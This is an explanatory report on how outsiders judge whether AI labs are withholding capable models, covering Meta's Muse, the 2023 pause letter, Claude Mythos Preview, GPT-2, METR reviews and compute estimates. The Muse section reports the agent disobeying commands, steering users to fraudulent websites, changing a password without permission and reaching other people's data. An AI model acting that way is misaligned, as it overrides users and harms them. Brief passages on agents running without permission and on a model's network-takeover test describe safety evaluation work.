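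Later reporting supported the delay but made the decision to end it look less responsible. According to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*, Meta had a version it could have released by about April and then spent months on safety features. In tests with employees, the agent sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. In August, an agent from Instinct, a 14-person startup, became popular. Three people with knowledge of a meeting that month said Zuckerberg declared Muse ready despite the risks because he feared losing ground. Two of them said his senior staff knew of a recent test in which the agent had changed a user's password without permission. Meta denies that pressure from Instinct drove the decision.

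Problems continued after the launch. One Meta employee used Muse to follow fishing weather and tides, and it unexpectedly sent him two bank balances that he feared belonged to someone else. Another employee got a reminder to answer a message on the encrypted service Signal, although she didn't recall giving Muse access to it. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes both cases, which come from internal posts. People had downloaded the app more than 10 million times by then.

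Zuckerberg's claim that Meta delayed Muse for safety is probably true. The people who told reporters about the August meeting had no obvious interest in making him look careful, yet according to the account based on their information, Meta had indeed held Muse back over safety concerns. His post leaves out why the delay ended when it did. If the sources are right, Meta was willing to wait only until a competitor gave it much to lose by waiting.

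The evidence that Muse was ready in April is weaker, because it comes mainly from Shah, who works for Meta. Early versions ran on Anthropic's models, and Meta had no suitable model of its own until Muse Spark in April. Meta may have spent some of the following months making Muse work well with that model. Outsiders can't tell how long Meta would have waited if safety had been its only concern.

### Calls for a pause from those who are behind

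A lab that is behind can also call for all labs to pause. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk, who was among the first to sign, had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada less than two weeks earlier, and the public didn't learn of it until April.

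Critics concluded that Musk wanted time to catch up. The letter's terms would have suited him. OpenAI had already built GPT-4, so a pause on training more powerful models would have stopped its next model while leaving newcomers free to hire staff, buy chips and train anything weaker. Musk did much of this over the following months. xAI's first model, Grok, came out in November 2023 and was weaker than GPT-4 on xAI's own tests, so Musk could have built it without breaking the pause he had asked for.

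The signatories argued that labs were racing to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. They wanted all the key developers to join a public, verifiable pause, and governments to impose one if the labs refused. Developers would use the time to agree on safety rules and have outside experts audit compliance. Many signatories, such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had no company that stood to gain. Musk had warned about AI since at least 2014, long before he had a lab that was behind. In July 2023 he said he would still pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would build his own.

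Musk's motive affects how much his signature counts as evidence. If he would have signed whether or not he believed in the danger, his signature isn't evidence of danger, and neither is a rival's restraint if the rival would have held back anyway. But his motive doesn't make the letter's arguments any weaker. Those depend on whether labs can control their systems and what people could do in six months.

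Anyone who dismisses Musk's support for a pause because it suited him should also dismiss the opposition of OpenAI and its investors, who had a great deal of money at stake in continuing. Both sets of interests still matter for the design of a pause. A limit set at the level of the leading model lets other labs catch up, which gives the leader a reason to refuse. The labs behind would object to freezing every lab where it stands, because that would preserve the leader's advantage.

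In 2026, support for a slowdown did not come only from companies that were behind. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene* (2026) reports that Amodei and Altman, whose companies were at the frontier, both supported slowing down that September, and that Musk backed them. Zuckerberg, whose company had spent years trying to catch up, argued that each lab could set a safe pace for itself. Leaders can gain from a slowdown too, for instance if it protects their position, and a lagging company may think it has a better chance if everyone keeps moving.

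### When caution looks like lag

A cautious lab may prefer to look slow. If it says that its model is too dangerous to release, it may attract thieves and regulators, and competitors will learn that such a model is possible. Saying that the model isn't ready attracts much less attention. The closest documented example is again Google, which judged LaMDA partly against its principles on safety and fairness. Fox Business reports that after the *Wall Street Journal* uncovered the internal dispute, a Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product that people could safely use every day. He described a decision that was partly about risk in mostly technical terms. The explanation may still have been sincere, since a chatbot that gives toxic answers is both unsafe and unfinished.

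A lab can also keep quiet about a lead so that its rivals won't speed up. Anthropic says it did something like this with its first chatbot, Claude. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023 about a week before Claude's launch, it wrote that it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It said it was deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

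Evidence from the time supports part of this account. In April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT, Anthropic researchers published a paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant with human feedback, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. So Anthropic had a working conversational model when it said it did, and specialists could have known about it. The employee who dated a model comparable to ChatGPT to May 2022 gave a similar account. Anthropic had also announced $580 million in new funding that April, so it could probably have afforded at least a small launch.

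Anthropic's motive is harder to confirm. It was a young research company without a consumer product, and may have preferred research to building one. It published its explanation just as it began looking for customers, when a reputation for restraint was useful. No outside organisation has published a comparison of the spring 2022 model with the first ChatGPT. Still, the stated reason fits the company's founding purpose, and the decision turned out to give up a large commercial opportunity. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within two months and became the product that most people associated with AI.

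If Anthropic's account is right, even a competitor that knew about the chatbot in the summer of 2022 could have wrongly assumed that Anthropic was silent because it considered the chatbot too dangerous for public use. Anthropic's stated worry was about how other labs would react, and that worry became much weaker once ChatGPT was out and they were already reacting.

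## Claude Mythos Preview: a withheld model whose ability was tested

Nobody outside Anthropic published a test of the chatbot the company held back in 2022. But when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, outside organisations were soon using and testing it. Their results leave little doubt that Anthropic had a frontier system, but people still disagree about why the company didn't release it to the public.

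### The announcement

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. The model had looked so capable in training that the company first spent 24 hours checking its alignment, in case it damaged internal systems. Anthropic had never done such a review before, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. The public learned of the model in March through a data leak, as Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

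The official announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on 7 April. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not plan a general release, but it gave access to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

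The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and $125 per million output tokens. RDCO's *Anthropic’s New Model, The Mythos Wolf, Glasswing and Alignment* (2026) points out that this was five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model.

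Anthropic said it withheld the model because attackers could use the same skills as defenders. It wanted maintainers to fix their software first, and safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs before it offered models of this class to everyone. In the system card, Anthropic said its decision was "largely due to" the model's hacking abilities, so it may have had other reasons too. It added in a footnote that its safety policy had not required the decision.

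### Four explanations

The case that release would have been dangerous rests on attackers being able to use a newly found flaw at once, while defenders have to write a fix and then wait for users to install it. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi predicts chaos if anyone with a credit card had been able to use the model, because it would have given attackers ways into nearly all the world's software. On this view, even a short head start for defenders is valuable. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long.

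In *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery points to a shortage of compute. He argues that chips serving one customer cannot serve another, and that Anthropic already had too few for the models it was selling. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* mentions outages and a decision to stop supporting outside agent tools such as OpenClaw. Releasing Mythos Preview to subscribers who don't pay by usage would have made the shortage much worse. If prices are a rough guide to the compute each model needs, moving a fifth of Opus use to Mythos Preview would have raised the total needed by 80%.

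OpenAI offered this explanation in a note to some of its investors in the week of the announcement. The earliest dated report of the note is Ghaffary's *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*, which Bloomberg published on 9 April. OpenAI gave its own 2025 capacity as 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. It also cited Thompson's suggestion that a shortage of computing capacity may have affected the Mythos decision. When Bloomberg asked for comment, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement about a deal for more chips.

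The note adds little to Thompson's argument because OpenAI was citing an outside analyst and had an obvious interest in telling investors that a competitor was short of chips. The note's capacity figures are more useful, but the figure for Anthropic is a competitor's estimate. taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* also describes a memo from that week and does not mention Mythos.

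High cost is a separate explanation from a chip shortage, although people often confuse them. A company with too few chips has to ration access or turn customers away, but a company with an expensive model can serve anyone who pays enough. In *The Compute Confession*, published on the day of the announcement, Pouladian (2026) argued that Anthropic could not afford to run its new model and that its talk of a responsible preview hid a hardware problem. The argument is strongest for subscriptions. At the preview's price, $20 buys 160,000 output tokens, so an agent working on a large program might use up a customer's $20 monthly fee in a day.

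The last explanation is publicity. Thompson accused Anthropic of using disaster as marketing and compared the company to the boy who cried wolf, though he added that the wolf did eventually come. A model that is supposedly too dangerous to sell attracts attention that a good benchmark score would not, and most customers can't try it to find out whether it falls short. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published 244 pages about a model it wasn't selling commercially, which it had never done before. The company was also considering a stock market listing.

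More than one of these explanations can be true. Thompson himself supported Anthropic's plan to fix software before attackers could exploit it, while also thinking that the company had too little compute and wanted to stop Chinese labs from copying the model by distillation. The explanations do lead to different expectations:

| | Price | Partners | Later release | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
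| **Danger** | No clear prediction | Organisations that can fix important software | When safeguards work | Exceptional hacking ability |
| **Too little compute** | High enough to limit demand | Few, chosen for what they will pay | When chips or efficiency allow | No clear prediction |
| **High cost** | High enough to cover costs | Anyone who will pay | At a high price, or once the model is cheaper to run | No clear prediction |
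| **Publicity** | No clear prediction | Famous names | While attention is high | Few tests, or weaker results than claimed |

### What outsiders found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tried Mythos Preview on its simulated corporate network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model succeeded in 6 of 10.

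Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better, since two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But a model without real skill would be unlikely to complete a 32-step attack even once. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results don't show how the model would do against a well-protected company.

METR measured more general ability. Its time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, compared with about 12 for Opus 4.6. It could not give a more exact figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The result supports Anthropic's claim that it had a frontier system, but METR's tasks mostly concern software and research, so the result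 is only indirect evidence about hacking.

The flaws were also evidence, because maintainers fixed those in OpenBSD, the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg, and would have had no reason to do so if the reports had been wrong. For many flaws without a fix, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had already written the document in April. A lab can use this method to prove later that it had a capability, without giving the capability away in the meantime.

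Google and Microsoft, which develop their own models, were among the launch partners. At least two potential competitors could therefore judge Mythos Preview's ability directly instead of guessing at it.

The most serious challenge to Anthropic's account came from AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding security flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), it isolated the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised and gave that code to smaller models, many of them cheap and open to anyone. All eight models recognised one of the main examples. If attackers could already find such flaws with public models, withholding Mythos gave less protection.

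However, AISLE had told the models where to look. Many of them also reported a fault in code that developers had already fixed, and such false alarms matter a great deal in a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections, of which 10 are faulty, and a small model flags every faulty section but also a fifth of the sound ones. It will produce about 2,000 false alarms, and only about one warning in 200 will be right. AISLE argued that good software around a small model can filter out many of these false alarms. AISLE's test suggests that the gap between Mythos Preview and public models was smaller than the headlines implied, but not that public models could have matched Mythos Preview's results unaided.

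These findings are evidence against the claim that Anthropic exaggerated an ordinary model for publicity. Anthropic could still have publicised a real danger partly because the publicity was useful. The findings also do not show whether compute or cost contributed to the decision to withhold the model, since a model can be both dangerous and expensive.

### Price, partners and the June release

The price is consistent with a chip shortage or high costs. The $100 million of free use is weaker evidence against a shortage than its size suggests, because a company short of chips could still have provided it. Anthropic said that month that its revenue was running at $30 billion a year, so $100 million was little more than a day's sales.

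The restriction to cybersecurity is harder to explain by compute or cost. If Anthropic had only needed to limit demand, it could have sold Mythos Preview for any use to any business willing to pay $125 per million tokens. Instead it turned away banks and software companies that might have paid full price for ordinary programming, and gave free use to open-source maintainers with little money. Many of the launch partners were rich, as Thompson says, but they also run or maintain much of the software that everyone else depends on, so the list fits the danger explanation as well as his.

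Anthropic's risk report describes Mythos Preview as "used heavily" inside the company for coding, generating data and other work. Customers would therefore have competed with Anthropic's own staff for chips, as Thompson's argument implies.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it was more confident in its safeguards. Anthropic said that the hackers it brought in to bypass these safeguards had all failed, according to Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public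 use*.

This is close to what Anthropic had said it would do. In April it said that a wider release would require better safeguards, and it promised to try them on an Opus model first. Anthropic deserves some credit for making this prediction and keeping to it, though it also controlled the outcome.

At the new price, compute could explain the June release just as easily. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two-fifths of the preview's price and twice that of Opus 4.8. By the same rough estimate as before, moving a fifth of Opus use to Fable 5 would raise the compute needed by 20%, compared with 80% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have waited until it had a model it had enough compute to serve, and finished the safeguards in the meantime. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not disclose the new models' size or design, so outsiders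 cannot tell whether the lower price came from a more efficient model, more chips or a smaller profit margin.

Other details point to commercial motives. Fable 5 also hands over requests that look like distillation attempts, so Anthropic was protecting its models from competitors as well as protecting the public from hackers. The release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed for its stock market listing. That timing fits the publicity explanation, but investors would have welcomed a strong new product whatever the reason for the earlier delay.

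In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei told Emily Chang that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in compute over a year, but revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter. He denied having bought too little compute by any reasonable standard. According to a summary published with the transcript, he also said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. This claim conflicts with the idea that a shortage of compute alone explains the decision, because a company loses little revenue by withholding a model it could not have served anyway. However, a chief executive who wanted credit for restraint would make the same claim.

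Danger probably influenced Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. It best explains why Anthropic refused to sell the model for ordinary work even at a very high price, and why access still depends on vetting. In October, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives security professionals three levels of access to its strongest models, depending on their work. Limited compute may well have been enough to keep Mythos Preview out of ordinary subscriptions in April, even if the model had been harmless. It remains unknown how much either reason mattered, and whether publicity affected the decision or only how Anthropic announced it.

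Anthropic's internal records could resolve much of this, most usefully its capacity plans from February and March. If the plans set aside chips for a general release in April, and managers cancelled it after seeing the security tests, danger was the deciding reason for withholding the model. If the plans included no general release regardless of the test results, a shortage of chips would have been enough to prevent one. Estimates of what the model cost to run would show whether the $125 price covered costs or was meant to keep demand down.

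Dated results from tests of the safeguards would show whether Fable 5 came out in June when the safeguards first worked or when chips became available. Drafts of the announcement and messages between the marketing and security teams would help show whether publicity was a motive, particularly if they predate the March leak. An auditor could check these records without publishing them.

### GPT-2 in 2019

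Thompson connects the Mythos decision to Amodei's long history of restricting models, going back to his time at OpenAI. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version less than a tenth that size. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and Anthropic faced the same accusation seven years later.

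OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model on 5 November. A shortage of compute could not explain the delay, because people who download a model run it on their own machines. GPT-2 is therefore a simpler case than Mythos Preview, and the main explanations for its delay are danger and publicity.

In August two graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, trained by a similar method. They estimated the computing would cost about $50,000. OpenAI had acknowledged in February that others could reproduce its work, and said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so.

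The replication made OpenAI's claim about its ability more credible by showing that the method worked for others. But it did not test OpenAI's own model, which outsiders could not fully do until November. Another attempt that summer shows why testing the model itself matters. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced GPT-2, then decided not to publish his full-size model after discussing the risks with others. His restraint was sincere, but tests later showed that his model was much weaker than the one he thought he had reproduced.

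The staged release also gave OpenAI some evidence about whether its fear was justified. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for text from the version public since August. Publishing the full model would therefore make false news only slightly more convincing. OpenAI reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far.

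That finding doesn't prove that the original fear was insincere, or even unreasonable. In February nobody knew how people would use such a model, and for six months the strongest versions were unavailable to most of those who might have misused them. But OpenAI kept its own model back for another eleven weeks after Gokaslan and Cohen released a similar one that anyone could download, and by then withholding it did little to protect the public. People could see early on that GPT-2's text was fluent, but they could only guess whether anyone would use it to cause serious harm. With Mythos Preview, outsiders could check the feared ability itself while Anthropic was still withholding the model.

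## What outsiders can learn about a lab's internal models

Outsiders need a lab's permission to test its internal models. They could test Mythos Preview while Anthropic was withholding it only because Anthropic let them. METR lists 15 evaluations of particular models and did 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which outsiders can test without permission because anyone can download the weights.

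The lab with four silent rivals can't demand to see their internal models, so it has to rely on reviews the rivals agreed to, whatever they or their staff choose to reveal, and its own estimates.

### Reviews by invitation

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then published a joint report that none of the four companies could veto.

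To find out whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission, METR had to study their abilities. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment. These findings describe the four companies as a group. METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, so a reader can't tell whether all four had agents this good.

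METR's executive summary also gives no figure for the gap between internal and public models, which would depend heavily on the dates compared. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview eight days into the assessment, the company announced it on 7 April, and METR published its report on 19 May. Someone who compared the internal models of March with the models the public knew about by 19 May would count Mythos Preview on both sides, and might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had no lead during the assessment.

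Participants could also leave without METR announcing it until they approved the use of their non-public information. A lab's absence from the report is therefore ambiguous, much like a missing release. The lab may have refused, or METR may never have asked it. It may also have joined, read its private report and left, either to hide a model far ahead of its competitors' or to hide one far behind. If those two motives are equally common, the lab's absence should not change estimates of its ability.

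A lab that stays in the review could mislead METR by handing over its second-best model, since visitors who come for a month might not learn of a better one. METR let companies remove or anonymise information, and mentioned this publicly only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

### Anthropic's unreleased models

METR's second exercise covered only Anthropic but in much more depth. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 key staff, and it published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* highlights the finding most relevant here, that Anthropic had three unreleased models. The report calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and they had finished training in July, August to September, and September to October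 respectively.

The public therefore learned of Model 2 about four months after its training ended, and of Model 4 within about two months. METR also mentions an unreleased model from 2022. This may be the chatbot that Anthropic held back that year. If so, the first outside account of it came four years late. These dates don't show when a model was ready to sell, because a lab may still have months of testing and safeguards work to do.

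The unreleased models also affected METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving. The company's system card for a small model, Haiku 5.5, had put the pace at 1.7 times the earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR raised this to 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks the internal results rule out the claim that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, which someone who looked only at public models could still make. The change in the estimate is small, though, compared with METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

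Readers can't check most of the underlying evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

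So the public has to take METR's word for a great deal. METR depends on good relations with the companies, which gives it a reason to be gentle, but it has contradicted Anthropic more than once. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and judged that the company's report did not adequately support it. In November, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated how much development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

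METR compared Anthropic's models with the company's own earlier ones. The lab in the example would therefore know that Anthropic had newer models than it was selling, but still not whether any of them matched the lab's own at finding security holes.

### Results from unreleased models

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without access to the model that helped produce it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He developed it with an internal version of Claude and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

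On 21 November, after a day of checking, two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, certified both the statement and the proof. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's own version of the hypothesis, so he had not proved something subtly different by mistake. Separate programs validated the proof, which runs to about 17 million lines. Eisenstadt and Metz reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also verified it on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, and Alpöge also claims to have proved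 a more general version.

None of these checks could show how much of the proof Claude produced. Outsiders have only Alpöge's account, which says that he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that his announcement didn't identify the version of Claude. The Lean files could be the same even if a public model had done much of the work.

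People have also questioned who contributed what to the solution OpenAI claimed in September for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents and reportedly spent millions of dollars. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, said that OpenAI's solution took the same route they had been following. OpenAI strongly denies accusations that it used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools. If the model did start from someone else's idea, its success would still be evidence of great technical skill, but weaker evidence that it can find such ideas itself.

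In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs, which anyone can run. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians will have to check those by hand. To judge the model's ability, a reader would also need to know how many problems it attempted. If it attempted 1,000 and all 722 results were correct, its success rate would be 72%. If it attempted 20,000, the rate would be under 4%, and the model would be much less useful to a customer with one problem to solve.

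Results like these can become public soon after the work is done, but the lab or its staff decide when to publish them. Alpöge told Dario Amodei about his proof on a Sunday night and published it that Friday, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He suggested that he had waited for the trading to start. In August Anthropic had said it didn't expect the methods Claude was then using to lead to a proof. Either the company made a large advance in three months or it had underestimated what it already had. Even a lab's sincere forecast can therefore mislead outsiders about its next model.

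A published result shows that a lab can do at least that much in one field. A lab that publishes nothing may have a weaker model, or may prefer that its mathematicians work on something else.

### What employees say

A claim reached Congress in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had far more powerful models than their public ones. It came from more than two dozen unnamed sources. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, also reported a debate inside both companies about whether to keep future frontier models internal. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied having the more powerful models. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

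The number of sources makes the story look stronger than it is. People at the same company see the same test results and talk to one another, and those who are worried are probably more likely to speak to a reporter. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI has a far better model in-house, and that a story like this is three times as likely to appear if it does. The story should raise the rival's estimate to 75%. Multiplying the odds by three again for each source would be a mistake, and would lead to near certainty after four or five.

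Staff can also exaggerate without meaning to. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly for this reason and partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

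Another possibility is that such stories are advertising. 第一财经's *模型太强而不敢发布”？* (2026), a report from a Chinese business news outlet, mentions that some people see such warnings as boastful marketing. Mills's story appeared five days after Anthropic became a listed company, and employees with shares stood to gain if investors believed in its secret models. That motive fits poorly with the sources who wanted to stop training, because a halt would probably have cost them money.

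The same Chinese report quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who said that many lab insiders he knew had gone from optimism to silence since June. Their silence resembles the missing physics papers that alerted Flyorov. But Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock market listing around the start of June, and companies preparing to list usually tell their staff to say less. Curran's observation is therefore weak evidence of a breakthrough.

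An employee can reveal a model as soon as it exists, long before any formal review, but such early accounts are vague. Mills's sources gave no test scores or training dates for the models they had in mind, so a competitor couldn't tell from the article how far ahead the models were or whether they were ready to release. METR's three unreleased models support the article's account of Anthropic. The best support for its account of OpenAI came from the company itself, two days before the article.

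### OpenAI's pretraining figures

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements that labs normally keep secret. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* tracks how well the company's base models predict the next token in a text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is:

−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*)

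A lower score means better predictions. If the score uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 means that the model gives the correct token an average probability of 37% (geometric mean). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a later score of 0.76, at which Pachocki said a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
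|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |

OpenAI's chart includes an internal model that comes after GPT-6.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi sees a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model. GPT-6.2 had been on sale for only five days. If the chart is accurate, OpenAI was already well ahead of its newest product on this measure, and a competitor who judged OpenAI by that product would have underestimated it.

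However, the measure covers only pre-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite coming out almost three years apart, because OpenAI made nearly all its progress in that time through post-training and reasoning. An outsider who had seen only these scores would have thought the company was making no progress. An outsider could also overestimate a lab, because an excellent base model may still need months of post-training before the lab can sell it.

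Comparing labs is harder still. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. No other lab's figures were available, and other labs would have their own test data. Labs also divide text into tokens differently, which affects log-perplexity because it is an average per token. Suppose two models predict a piece of code equally well, each with a total score of 1,000. If the code is 1,000 tokens long for the first model and 1,250 for the second, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. This difference comes entirely from how the labs divide the text, yet it is as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's first models near 0.8.

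Mint's *Explained* lists this problem with comparing labs among the weaknesses Pachocki acknowledged, along with the fact that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised the same objection. OpenAI changed how its own models divide text after GPT-4, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

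A lab that wanted to look stronger could choose test data very similar to its training data, and outsiders could not repeat a measurement made on private code. Pachocki wants labs to agree on perplexity limits that they will not cross until they can monitor their models better. Under such an agreement, any lab near a limit would have a reason to make its models look weaker than they are.

### Estimates from chips, release dates and followers

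An outsider can estimate a lab's computing power even if the lab reveals nothing about its models, because data centres are large and their power supplies are hard to hide. The computation available for a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed the lab achieves in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

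Outsiders may know fairly well how many chips a lab has, but they rarely know how the lab divides them between training, research and customers. If the lab uses a quarter of them for training, the total falls to about 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The total also doesn't show how much capability the lab gets from each operation. KSL reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for Anthropic's faster progress. An outsider who extrapolated from compute alone would have expected roughly the old pace. After a year of progress at 1.9 times that pace, their estimate would have been about eleven months behind.

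Chip counts are more useful for ruling out ability than for confirming it. With 5,000 chips of the same kind, the run in this example would take almost five years. A lab that small is therefore unlikely to have such a model, unless it has rented chips that outsiders don't know about or found a much more efficient training method. A lab that wanted to seem capable could announce a huge data centre long before most of its chips were working.

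Release dates are easier to find than chip counts, and people often use them to guess when the next model is due. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists intervals for Anthropic of less than three months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos. An observer who expected that pace to continue would find six months of silence very odd. But Todd warned that Mythos was a single data point, and that it might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

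The dates also depend on when a company chooses to announce a model. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum analysis of the same releases, notes that the Mythos announcement could easily have come much earlier or later. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and its staff had an early Mythos Preview before that month ended. The two-month gap between announcements therefore partly reflects how long Anthropic took to prepare Project Glasswing. To measure the pace of development properly, an outsider would need to know when staff first used each model, and labs seldom publish those dates.

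A third approach is to look at how quickly other developers catch up. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The lab in the example might reason that if developers with fewer chips need four months, its large rivals should need four months at most. It might then conclude that a rival that has been silent for eight months probably has the system and is withholding it.

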